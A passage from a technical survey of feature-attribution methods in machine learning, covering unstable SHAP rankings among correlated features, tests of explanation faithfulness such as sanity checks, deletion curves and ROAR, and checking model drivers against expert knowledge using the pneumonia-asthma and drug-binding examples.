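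Correlation makes the order of two features unstable only if they are also similarly important. In Caraker and colleagues' own simulated credit data, income and debt-to-income ratio had a correlation of 0.99 but swapped places in only 8% of cases, although they say the pair can swap about half the time. Income and credit score had a correlation of 0.98 but never swapped, because one was clearly more important. In real data from Lending Club, all three correlated pairs were stable. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped 48% of the time.

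They surveyed 77 public datasets and trained 20 boosted-tree models on each, changing only the random seed. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. Fifty-two datasets (68%) were unstable, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 77%. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

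A dataset counts as unstable if it has one unstable pair, even if both features are near the bottom of the list, so the figure does not mean that 68% of rankings are useless. Caraker and colleagues call it a conservative lower bound because a pair whose true rate is just above 10% often goes undetected with only 20 models. But the figure could also be too high, because a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. A dataset with 20 such independent pairs would have a 79% chance of being wrongly counted as unstable.

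Unstable rankings matter most when someone acts on the top feature. In a simulation with five correlated types of income, 43% of 6,602 rejected loan applicants would have received a different main reason for rejection from at least one of 25 retrained models.

### Averaging over retrained models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose, called DASH, gives up on ordering every pair:

1. Retrain the model about 25 times with different random seeds.
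2. Compute each feature's mean absolute Shapley score in every model, using the same test cases.
3. Average these scores over the models.
4. For each pair of features, divide the average difference by its standard error, and report a tie if the result is between −1.96 and 1.96.

In simulated data, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate within groups of correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%. Keeping the flip rate to 5% takes at least 2.71 × σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the average difference between the two features' scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. So 25 models are enough only if Δ is at least a third of σ. For the two tumour measurements, Δ is only 0.15σ, which requires about 120 models. With 25, their order still flipped 30% of the time. The paper reports no flips with 50, but only 50 models were available, so every ensemble of that size probably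 contained the same models.

A tie in step 4 means that the models don't show which feature ranks higher, though more models might. With hundreds of pairs, some will pass the test by chance.

Averaging also makes the ranking describe the training procedure rather than any one model. That is more useful to a scientist who wants a finding that others can reproduce, but an applicant rejected by a particular model should learn what that model used, even if a retrained model would have used something else. Rawal and colleagues argue that explanations should expose the differences between equally accurate models, because those differences can help someone choose between them. For example, if one model in ten relies on a protected characteristic such as sex, the average may hide it.

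### Groups and sets of good models

Grouping correlated features often avoids the problem with much less computation. Suppose income scores 3 and the ratio scores 1 in one model, those two scores are swapped in another, and loan size scores 2.5 in both. Income ranks first in one model and last in the other, but income and the ratio together score 4 in both, so the group ranks above loan size each time.

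To score a group of features, the analyst should add their signed scores for each case before taking absolute values. If a patient's scores for two features are +2 and −2, together they moved the prediction by 0, not 4. The analyst also has to decide which features to group. A correlation threshold is easy to apply, but someone who knows the field may prefer to group features that share a meaning, such as all measurements of tumour size. Another option is to drop the redundant features, though this changes the model and may lower its accuracy.

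Retraining with twenty-five random seeds samples only the models that the usual training procedure tends to produce. A more thorough approach considers every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best. Fisher and colleagues (2019) report the lowest and highest importance each feature has in this set. Unlike an average, this range shows whether a good model could do without a feature entirely. Laberge and colleagues (2023) keep only the orderings on which the good models agree, which leaves some pairs of features unranked. But the results depend on the tolerance, and finding the extremes is hard for complex models.

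### What to report

A useful report gives intervals, ties and groups instead of only a ranking. The example below is for an invented credit model retrained 25 times, with scores in percentage points of default risk.

| Rank | Feature or group | Mean absolute score | Middle 90% of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income and debt-to-income ratio | 6.1 | 5.8–6.4 |
| 2–3, tied | Loan size | 2.6 | 2.1–3.1 |
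| 2–3, tied | Years in current job | 2.5 | 2.0–3.0 |
| 4 | Previous default | 0.9 | 0.8–1.0 |

The table needs a note that a previous default adds 15 points for the 3% of applicants who have one, since this can't be seen from its average. Ties should be judged by the difference between two features within each model, not by whether their intervals overlap. If loan size scored 0.1 higher than years in current job in every model, their intervals would overlap almost completely, but their order would be certain.

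The report should also say what changed between the models. Caraker and colleagues found that rankings were identical across 50 seeds when each tree used every row and column. When they trained on different random samples of 80% of the rows, 45 pairs of features were unstable. A ranking that stays the same across seeds may still change when new data arrive, so resampling the training rows is the better test.

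## Testing whether scores reflect the model

When two methods disagree about a prediction, comparing their scores cannot show which one is right. Researchers therefore test for faithfulness, which is how well scores reflect what the model computes. This differs from plausibility, which is how reasonable the scores look to a person. A map of scores that highlights a tumour on an X-ray is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model relied on a hospital tag in the corner of the image.

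*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that counted more than 400 measures of explanation quality. Another review, cited in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models* (Islam, Weber and colleagues, 2025), found that 81% of works that called a machine-learning application explainable never measured the quality of the explanations.

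### Scrambling the weights or the labels

If scores describe what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduces two tests based on this idea. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the attribution map each time. The other shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. A method passes either test if the old and new maps are dissimilar, for example if the rank correlation between their pixel scores is low.

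The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed, as did a method that multiplies its maps by those from Grad-CAM. The maps from the failing methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a photograph without using any model.

The result for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. After several blocks of layers had been randomised, a bird was still recognisable in the maps, probably because both methods multiply by the input. The absolute values of the scores also stayed similar. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. An analyst who drops the signs to get a cleaner picture may therefore lose much of the information about the model.

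Passing the randomisation test proves only that the map depends on the weights. Binder, Weber and colleagues show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that maps of pure random noise get nearly perfect results, so the test favours noisy methods. They also tested methods by covering parts of images with blurred patches. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the effect on the output better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients did, the reverse of their ranking in the randomisation test.

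Some similarity between the maps before and after randomisation is also correct. When layers are randomised from the top down, the lower layers stay intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on it, even after the layers above are randomised, so the lake's score in a faithful map must stay low.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a method can fail the test because of the task. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that highlight it, which is correct for the trained network. They built tasks in which the two networks' maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. With guided backpropagation,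 the untrained network's map highlighted both photographs and the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso. The plain gradient did equally well. Their evidence consists of example maps, but it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training and that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) fixes the measurement in two ways. Smooth MPRT uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise. Efficient MPRT measures how much more complex the map becomes when all the weights are random, instead of comparing maps. With either fix, the result still depends on the task. The test is best for rejecting methods, and it does so more fairly on the espresso task than on a picture with only one object.

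### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve shows how the output changes as a tester masks the features from highest score to lowest. An insertion curve starts from a fully masked input and restores the features in the same order. A good ranking has a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve (*Sparks of Explainability*, 2025).

Suppose a network gives a photograph of four patches a 0.90 probability of showing a dog, and ranking B is ranking A in reverse.

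| Patches masked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Ranking B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Ranking A is better because masking its top patch removes most of the evidence. Its insertion area is 0.55, the same as ranking B's deletion area, because masking A's lowest-scoring patches first produces the same images as inserting its highest-scoring ones. *READ* (2026), a study of attribution for video models, subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.30 for ranking A. Some papers reverse the scale. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) measures how often masking words flips a language model's answer, so a larger deletion area is better.

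The result of a deletion test depends on which values replace the masked features. In the hospital example, age scores highest when the reference is the average patient. If the test instead resets features to the values of the 80-year-old with a planned operation, resetting age doesn't change the prediction, because both patients are 80. The scores then do badly on the test, although they are correct with the average patient as reference.

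A more serious problem is that masked inputs are unlike the training data. If grey squares lower the probability of "dog", the cause may be the missing ears or the squares themselves. *AgroVisNet* (2026) compared two versions of Grad-CAM with a random ranking on 200 photographs of diseased leaves. The Grad-CAM versions had deletion areas of 0.356 and 0.340, while the random ranking had 0.225, which is better. Without the random ranking, it would have been hard to tell that the Grad-CAM results were poor. The paper's explanation is that the leaf fills the frame, so removing one compact region leaves plenty of diseased texture. Another likely reason is that random deletion makes holes all over the leaf, which disturbs the network more. Grad-CAM did better than the random ranking on the insertion test.

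High insertion scores can also mislead. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised maps directly for the insertion curve and found that even black inputs with no content can produce high confidence. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that scores higher than leading methods on existing measures.

As in the AttriCoT comparison, these tests can favour methods that resemble them. Rawal and colleagues point out that, with the right perturbation, such a test can reproduce SHAP or LIME exactly, which gives that method a perfect result. A good deletion or insertion result shows that the top features control this model's output under one way of masking, but not that they would do so on realistic inputs.

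### Removing and retraining

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", makes masked inputs normal by training on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the procedure:

1. Score the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Remove the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30%, from all of them.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
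4. Repeat with other percentages, and with pixels chosen at random.

A method passes if accuracy falls further than with random removal. The paper checked this on artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 were informative. With the worst possible ranking, which removes the 12 useless features first, accuracy stayed the same until 75% of the features had gone, as it should. A test without retraining did not show this. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) found that retraining had a similar benefit in a related test. Without it, the conclusions varied between network designs and datasets.

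The drawback of retraining is that it produces a different model from the one whose scores are being tested. In the earlier example, the model uses the Celsius temperature and ignores the equivalent Fahrenheit column, so correct scores put Celsius first. But when ROAR removes Celsius, the new model learns to use Fahrenheit, so accuracy does not fall and the scores look wrong. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as more of a test of whether scores find the key features of a dataset. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) proposes a version for text that recomputes the scores after each retraining. In the temperature example, it would remove Fahrenheit next, and accuracy would then fall.

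Photographs are highly redundant because neighbouring pixels are nearly the same. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP did not reduce accuracy on small photographs until 70% of the pixels were gone. This does not prove that the original network ignored those pixels, since a new network can probably reconstruct much of the picture from the rest.

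Solid patches are harder to reconstruct than scattered pixels, which gives smooth maps an advantage. The same paper improved its own method's result by smoothing the maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that this is a general problem. Processing a map without using the model or the data cannot add information about the model, yet it often improves the ROAR result. Blurrier maps did better on three image datasets.

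A mask can also reveal the answer. If a perfect map marks exactly the pixels of a cat, blacking them out leaves a cat-shaped silhouette. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains how a retrained network can learn the class from such shapes, which makes a good map look bad. A later test, ROAD, fills the holes with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels, which hides the shape and makes retraining unnecessary. But Song and colleagues found the same preference for blurry maps in ROAD, and the 2025 survey reports that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion rank methods differently. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) instead regenerates the input without the content in question and compares the effect with that of deleting the same amount at random.

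### Models with a known answer

Benchmarks with planted ground truth avoid much of this difficulty because researchers build the data so that they can find out what the model relies on. FunnyBirds, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe and extend, consists of artificial pictures of birds with six parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail. The combination of parts determines which of 50 classes a bird belongs to. Some birds in the training pictures have missing parts, so removing a wing does not produce an unfamiliar image. A part's true importance is the fall in the network's output when that part is removed. This is one-at-a-time masking, so it has the "1 OR 1" problem, in which parts that can replace each other get a "true" importance of zero.

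Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adapted the design to silhouettes, time series and tables, tested nine methods and report significant limitations. In their test on tables, however, a method can measure a feature's contribution correctly and still fail. Each of three features has 101 levels, and its true importance is defined as the change in the model's output when the feature drops by one level. This is a slope, while several of the tested methods measure contributions from a reference of zero. The labels depend on whether a weighted sum of sine curves exceeds 0.6. The first feature adds 0.5 to that sum at its highest level compared with zero, but lowering it by one level from there changes the sum by only 0.00006. *XAI-Units* (2025) instead defines the correct scores of its hand-built models relative to a reference, which better suits methods that use one.

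*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested scores for the internal features of language models. It used 100 pairs of texts that differed by a single edit, so the researchers knew which features should matter. SHAP ranked an affected feature above a random one 79% of the time when the edit inserted something, but only 52% of the time, barely better than chance, when the edit removed something. The known answer was imperfect, since the measured output moved in the expected direction for only 70% of insertions and 77% of removals.

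In their watermark experiment, Clark and colleagues kept the test images the same and changed what the networks had learned. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of 9,600 photographs. A watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats in one version, on half of each in another, and on none in the third. The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their AUC, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. Yet five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all the networks. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the watermarked area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%.

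This is strong evidence that a highlighted watermark does not prove that a network learned a shortcut. It is weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful, because a watermark can also affect a network trained without watermarks. The AUC of such networks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had watermarks. The researchers also used absolute values, which can hide differences between networks, as Adebayo and colleagues found.

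*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cautions that success on planted data may not carry over to real data either. The safest benchmark resembles the intended use and measures the same quantity as the method.

### Overlap with an object's outline

Localisation scores compare a map with an outline that a person drew around the relevant object. In one common version, if the outline contains K pixels, the tester takes the K highest-scoring pixels and reports the share that falls inside the outline. A random map scores, on average, the share of the image that the outline covers.

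Cedro and Chlebus used this measure in their study of 11 vision models. The table compares their results with that chance level. Its ranges cover all 11 models and all five attribution methods.

| Dataset | Chance level | Share inside the outline | AUC of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 18% | 20–38% | 0.98–1.00 |
| Photographs of pets | 30% | 29–46% | 0.85–1.00 |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 1.4% | 0.9–3.3% | 0.77–0.87 |

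Even the best maps were not far above chance. In 90 comparisons within families of models, the largest model did best in 11, a smaller one matched or beat it in 31, and the other 48 showed no significant difference. Pretraining the network on other images made the maps depend more on the weights but did not consistently improve the overlap.

The low overlap for collapsed lungs could mean that the models rely on something outside the marked area, as Cedro and Chlebus suggest. It could also mean that the maps are wrong, or too coarse for such small areas. The score can't distinguish these possibilities because it measures plausibility. If a model relies on a hospital tag, a faithful map highlights the tag and gets a low score, while an unfaithful map that highlights the lung gets a high one. Rawal and colleagues object more generally that comparing every model with the same "correct" explanation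 rewards a method for hiding differences between models.

Overlap tests faithfulness only when the tester knows what the model relies on, as in the espresso task. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe another such design, in which researchers paste objects onto unrelated backgrounds. They can then train one network to name the object and another to name the scene, and check that the two networks' maps for the same picture highlight different regions. A good result still does not show that the map would help a radiologist, because showing that requires a study with radiologists.

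### Stability under small changes

A stability test changes an input slightly and measures how much the scores change. A method passes if its scores change little, but this is weak evidence that they reflect the model, because a method that gives every input the same scores would also pass. A large change in the scores is not always a fault, because if the model's slope changes sharply near the input, a faithful gradient must change with it.

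Islam and colleagues measure consistency with the coefficient of quartile variation, (Q₃ − Q₁) / (Q₃ + Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the limits of the middle half of the scores. If the middle half of a feature's scores lies between 0.8 and 1.2 days, the coefficient is 0.4 / 2.0 = 0.2. The formula is unsuitable for scores that change sign. With limits of −0.9 and 1.1 days, the spread is five times as large, but the coefficient is 2.0 / 0.2 = 10, which is 50 times as large.

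Once repeated runs have shown the size of the sampling error, the analyst should change the input by no more than its measurement error, such as a few tenths of a degree for a patient's temperature, and compute the scores again. If the prediction barely changes but a different feature ranks first, nobody should act on the ranking for that case, even if both sets of scores are correct.

### Recovering the prediction from the top features

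AXE, a recent alternative for tabular data, tests explanations without masking inputs or needing a known answer. For each case, it takes the features with the largest absolute scores and finds the cases in the dataset with the most similar values on those features. It then uses the model's predictions for these neighbours to guess what the model predicted for the original case. The explanations pass if the guesses are usually right.

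A model can be built so that its scores look harmless, and Rawal and colleagues, who developed AXE, report that AXE detected this in every case they tested. But AXE measures whether the top features carry information about the prediction, not whether the model uses them. For the model that uses the temperature in Celsius, an explanation that lists only the Fahrenheit column would score just as well as one that lists the Celsius column. Changing each column separately and rerunning the model would reveal the mistake, but it would also create patient records with contradictory temperatures.

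## Checking the drivers of predictions against domain knowledge

A score can be faithful to a model that relies on irrelevant features, as with the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting". Noticing this takes someone who knows the field and a procedure that makes it hard for that person to explain away unexpected scores.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the researchers still decided against using the network on patients because a less accurate model made of readable rules had learned that a history of asthma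 lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The network had almost certainly learned the same thing.

*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account, reports that the team asked the project's doctors about the rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that made these patients low-risk.

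An interpretable model, not an attribution method, exposed this problem. The team knew how to correct the asthma effect in the network, but they worried that nobody could read the network to find out what else it might have learned, such as a similar effect for pregnant women.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate readable model to one of the project's datasets, which has 14,199 patients, 46 features and 1,542 deaths. The model sums one curve per feature and ten pairwise interaction terms. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The model also learned the asthma pattern. Because all its curves are visible, it is a good model for practicing a check that would normally rely on attribution scores.

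### Write down expectations first

Experts should write down what they expect before they see any scores. For each feature, they should record the direction and rough shape of its effect, and any other features they expect to change it. If two experts do this separately, their disagreements show which expectations are too uncertain to count against the model.

The expectations in this table are invented, but the last column comes from the real model.

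| Feature | What a doctor might expect | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Risk rises steadily from middle age | Flat until 50, a fast rise from 66 to 90, small jumps at 67 and 86, a fall after 100 |
| Asthma | Higher risk | Lower risk |
| Chronic lung disease | Higher risk | Lower risk |
| Blood urea nitrogen | Higher risk above 30 | Low risk below 30, higher risk from 50 to 200, reduced risk at exactly 0 |
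| Heart rate | Higher risk at both extremes | Higher risk at both extremes, but no recorded rates from 40 to 120 |
| Temperature | Higher risk with a high fever | Low risk from 36 to 40°C, much higher risk above 40.5°C |
| Cancer | Higher risk | Higher risk, especially for the youngest patients |

The experts should also list features that should not matter, such as a record number, and features that will not be available when the model is used. One of the 46 pneumonia features is whether the patient was admitted through the emergency room. If the model will help decide whether to admit patients, the team should ask whether that value is known before the decision. A feature that reveals the outcome or a later decision is a form of leakage, which makes a model look more accurate in testing than it will be in use.

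Caruana and colleagues also built a hospital readmission model with 3,956 features, too many for anyone to write down an expectation for each. For models with fewer than about 50 terms, they recommend showing experts the terms in an order familiar to them. For larger models, they recommend sorting the terms by a mixture of measures, including the largest effect a term has on any patient.

### Fix the question, the reference and the scale

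"Risk of death" could mean the risk with the usual care or the risk if the hospital sends the patient home. The pneumonia records contain deaths only under the care patients received. The doctors' belief that asthma is dangerous and the model's lower predicted risk for patients with asthma are therefore both correct, because they concern different risks. In a talk, Caruana (2022) called the uncorrected model a good one for health insurers but said it needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. A team that first wrote down the target as "risk of death if we do not admit this patient" might have noticed the problem before training a model.

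The output scale also affects how large a driver looks. The curves in the pneumonia model are in log odds, and being 86 years old adds 0.35, which multiplies the odds of death by 1.42. This would raise a patient's risk from 10% to 13.6%, or from 50% to 58.7%. An expert who thinks in percentage points needs to see both figures.

For a feature without interactions, the height of the curve at the patient's value is also the feature's marginal Shapley score, with all the training patients as the reference. The same comparison with expectations therefore works for the scores of a model too complex to read directly.

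The record of these choices can be short. Sarpong and Commey give an example for a credit model with 14 features. It lists the output (the probability of default), the rule for absent features (marginal), the reference (1,000 training rows) and a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

Sometimes it is most useful to attribute the difference between two outcomes. *Quantitative interpretation explains machine learning models for chemical reaction prediction* checks a model that predicts the products of reactions. The researchers chose reactions that had two plausible products and well-established chemical causes. They attributed the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong products, then could compare the scores with an accepted explanation.

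### Compare the whole dataset, subgroups and single cases

A global ranking can rank a feature low because it affects few patients, so the team should look up every feature on the experts' list and average its signed scores within subgroups. Suppose 10% of patients have asthma and, in the model, it lowers their log odds of death by 0.3. Its mean absolute score over all patients is only 0.054, but its average signed score among patients with asthma is −0.27, which shows the wrong sign.

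Examining a single case shows whether its drivers make sense together. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the four largest terms were counts of earlier hospital stays. The next two were large doses of an antibiotic and a heart drug, which suggested a stubborn infection and heart disease. A doctor can check all of this against the patient's chart.

The cases should include the model's worst errors, since a fault that lowers accuracy will often show up there. But reviewing errors would not have revealed the asthma problem, because most patients with asthma survived and the model's predictions of low risk for them looked right in the test data. Reviewers should also examine confident, correct predictions, especially predictions of low risk for patients they would have considered high-risk.

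### Plot response curves

A surprising score is a reason to check how the model responds to the feature, which a response curve shows directly. To make one, the analyst takes a single case, sets the feature to a series of values, reruns the model for each value with everything else unchanged, and plots the outputs. Averaging the curves of many cases gives a partial dependence plot.

Bilodeau and colleagues ran the model on 20 copies of each case, varying the feature in even steps up to 10% of its range on either side of its original value. They compared the average output for the higher values with the average for the lower ones. Testing whether a feature has any effect can take fewer runs. If the output can change no faster than one-for-one with the feature, five random values have a 92% chance, by their formula, of revealing a 1% change in the output within a 5% change in the feature.

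An average curve can hide opposite effects in different groups. In the pneumonia model, risk rises with age for patients without cancer, but for patients with cancer it is highest among the youngest. Caruana and colleagues suggest that this reflects the difference between childhood and adult cancers. Plotting the two groups separately would show the interaction, while an average curve would mostly show the larger group.

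A curve should also come with a count of the cases at each value. For 91% of the pneumonia patients, the recorded heart rate is 0, because the dataset uses 0 for any rate that was normal or not measured. No patient has a recorded rate from 40 to 120, so the curve over that range was not fitted to any cases. Testing the model by changing a patient's heart rate from 0 to 80 would create a record unlike any in the training data, even though 80 is a normal rate.

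### Find the cause of each mismatch

A mismatch between scores and expectations can have four kinds of cause, and each calls for a different test.

| Cause | Typical sign | Test that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact of the scoring method | The score is surprising but the response curve is not | Vary the feature and rerun the model, then recompute the score with more samples or another reference |
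| Model fault | The pattern is not in the data, or comes and goes between training runs | Retrain on other samples of the data, or change the model's design |
| Data fault | The pattern is in the data because of leakage, coding, missing values or the way people acted | Inspect the raw records, drop or recode the feature and retrain, and test on a site or period with different practices |
| Incomplete expert knowledge | The pattern survives all these tests and other experts can explain it | Test the explanation on new data or in an experiment |

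Varying the feature is a sensible first check because it takes only a few runs and shows whether the model has any behavior to explain. If the resulting curve confirms a surprising score, the feature may still be a suppressor, which a good model should use.

The fall in risk after age 100 is probably a model fault. Few patients were over 95, and the curve varied widely in that range when Caruana and colleagues retrained the model on 100 resampled datasets. They were less sure about the jump at 86, which may be noise or may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. They suggest training on another sample to see whether the jump persists.

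A fault can also lie in a model's design. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. Several atoms in one molecule got identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms, a difference a chemist would expect to matter. The researchers found that the network's design did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

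The low risk at a blood urea nitrogen of 0 comes from the data, where a 0 usually means that nobody ordered the test. Doctors tend not to order it for patients who look healthy, so the feature reflects the doctor's impression as well as the patient's blood, and the pattern should disappear at a hospital that tests everyone. The jump at age 67 may have a similar explanation. The curve was fairly stable there, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement changes people's health insurance and how soon they seek care. In his talk, Caruana warned that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human behaviour or policy.

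In the readmission model, a few recent outpatient visits raise the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 in a year lower it. Many of the patients with that many visits are on dialysis and get regular care when they come in once or twice a week. This pattern could correct an expert who reasonably expected more visits to mean a higher risk.

The asthma mismatch shows why one test is often not enough:

1. **Vary the feature.** Adding asthma to a patient's record lowers the predicted risk, so the surprise is not an artefact of a scoring method.
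2. **Train other models.** The rule learner, logistic regression and the additive model all learned the pattern, so it is not a quirk of one of them.
3. **Inspect the records.** Patients with asthma really did die less often.
4. **Drop the feature and retrain.** This shows how much accuracy depends on the asthma column. It cannot show that the pattern has gone, because wheezing and chronic lung disease are also features and may carry part of it.
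5. **Test at another hospital.** If that hospital also sends patients with asthma to intensive care, the pattern will appear there too and look like a medical fact. The test is informative only if the two hospitals treat these patients differently.
6. **Compare treatment.** Comparing the care that patients with and without asthma received tests the doctors' explanation directly.

The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern that researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also get earlier and more aggressive care, but they call for further investigation before anyone edits the model.

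### Molecules that bind for the wrong reason

In drug discovery, researchers train networks to predict whether a molecule will bind to a protein. Chemists often do not know which parts of the molecule cause binding, so they have no firm expectations to compare with the attribution scores. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018), McCloskey, Taly and colleagues avoided this problem by making up a rule for binding, using it to label real molecules, and training networks on those labels.

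They did this for 16 rules, such as "contains a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl ring". For each rule, they balanced the data so that every combination of the relevant chemical groups was equally common. They then scored each atom with Integrated Gradients and calculated an "attribution AUC". For a rule that requires certain groups, this is the chance that an atom in one of those groups scores higher than an atom elsewhere in the molecule, so random scores would give 0.5. These are some of the results for one of the two network designs they tested.

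| Rule | AUC of the network | Attribution AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Phenyl ring | 0.995 | 0.98 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl ring | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The low values could mean that the networks had learned the wrong rule or that the scores were wrong. McCloskey and colleagues settled the question by editing molecules and rerunning the networks. One molecule that satisfied the three-group rule had a predicted binding probability of 0.97, but some atoms outside the three groups had high scores. The researchers changed those atoms and moved the amine one carbon further away. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, but its predicted probability was only 0.20.

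They found at least one such edit for every rule with a low attribution AUC, which shows that the networks were at fault. They don't report how many edits they tried, so the result doesn't show how often the networks would fail on new molecules.

The researchers then tested a real hypothesis, that binding to the protein ADRB2 requires a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain attached to a charged amine. They relabelled 15,224 molecules from an existing dataset to fit this hypothesis. The network's AUC on held-out molecules was 1.0, but its attribution AUC was 0.11, far worse than chance. Only the amine consistently scored high. When they edited a molecule so that it no longer satisfied the hypothesis, its predicted probability fell only from 0.999 to 0.995.

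This shows that a network can get perfect test results on these molecules without learning the rule behind the labels, so a network trained on the real binding data could probably do the same. It does not show whether the hypothesis about ADRB2 is true. The method is useful wherever experts have a hypothesis but no known answer. An expert must design the edits, because removing an atom can create a chemically invalid molecule, and the output may change for that reason alone.

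*Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs' Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It applied four attribution methods to networks that predict how drugs interact with two large families of proteins. The methods often picked overlapping sets of atoms, and those atoms tended to touch the protein. But all four methods use gradients, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Much of a drug that fits snugly into a protein touches it anyway, so the contact result is most informative when compared with the result for randomly chosen atoms.

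A simpler possible explanation is that the network ignores the protein and highlights the same atoms because they are common in successful drugs. *A Small Step Toward Generalizability* recounts several studies in which networks separated binding from non-binding molecules using the molecule alone. Removing the protein from the input and measuring the loss of accuracy tests whether the network uses the protein.

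### Why agreement is weak evidence

Agreement with domain knowledge can mislead. The ADRB2 network relied on an amine that is part of the chemists' hypothesis, so a chemist who saw the amine highlighted might well have approved the network, even though it made almost no use of the rest of the hypothesis. Scores can also look right when they are unfaithful to the model, as with the methods that behave like edge detectors.

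Another reason to write down expectations before seeing the scores is that experts are good at explaining patterns after the fact. An expert can point to damaged lungs if a model associates asthma with a higher risk of death, or to intensive care if it associates asthma with a lower risk. Either explanation may be true, but the model's agreement with it isn't a successful test because the explanation came after the result.

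A long list of expected drivers also makes chance agreement more likely. Suppose experts name 10 of the 46 pneumonia features as important, and a model's top five features are chosen at random. There is a 6% chance that at least three of the five will be on the experts' list. If the experts name 20 features, the chance rises to 37%. A short list that states the direction of each feature's effect is much harder to match by luck.

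The drivers of a model's predictions can agree with experts' beliefs because both reflect the same mistake. If doctors wrongly believe that a symptom indicates a disease, and the training labels are those doctors' diagnoses, the model will learn to use the symptom to predict the disease, and the doctors will approve of it as a driver.

Disagreement between attribution scores and domain knowledge is usually more informative than agreement, because it shows where to run a direct test. Features whose scores match expectations also need some testing. The analyst should vary a few that should matter to confirm that the output changes as expected, and a few that should not matter to confirm that it stays the same. Only experiments with people can show whether they notice faulty models when given attribution scores.

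### Attempts to measure expert alignment

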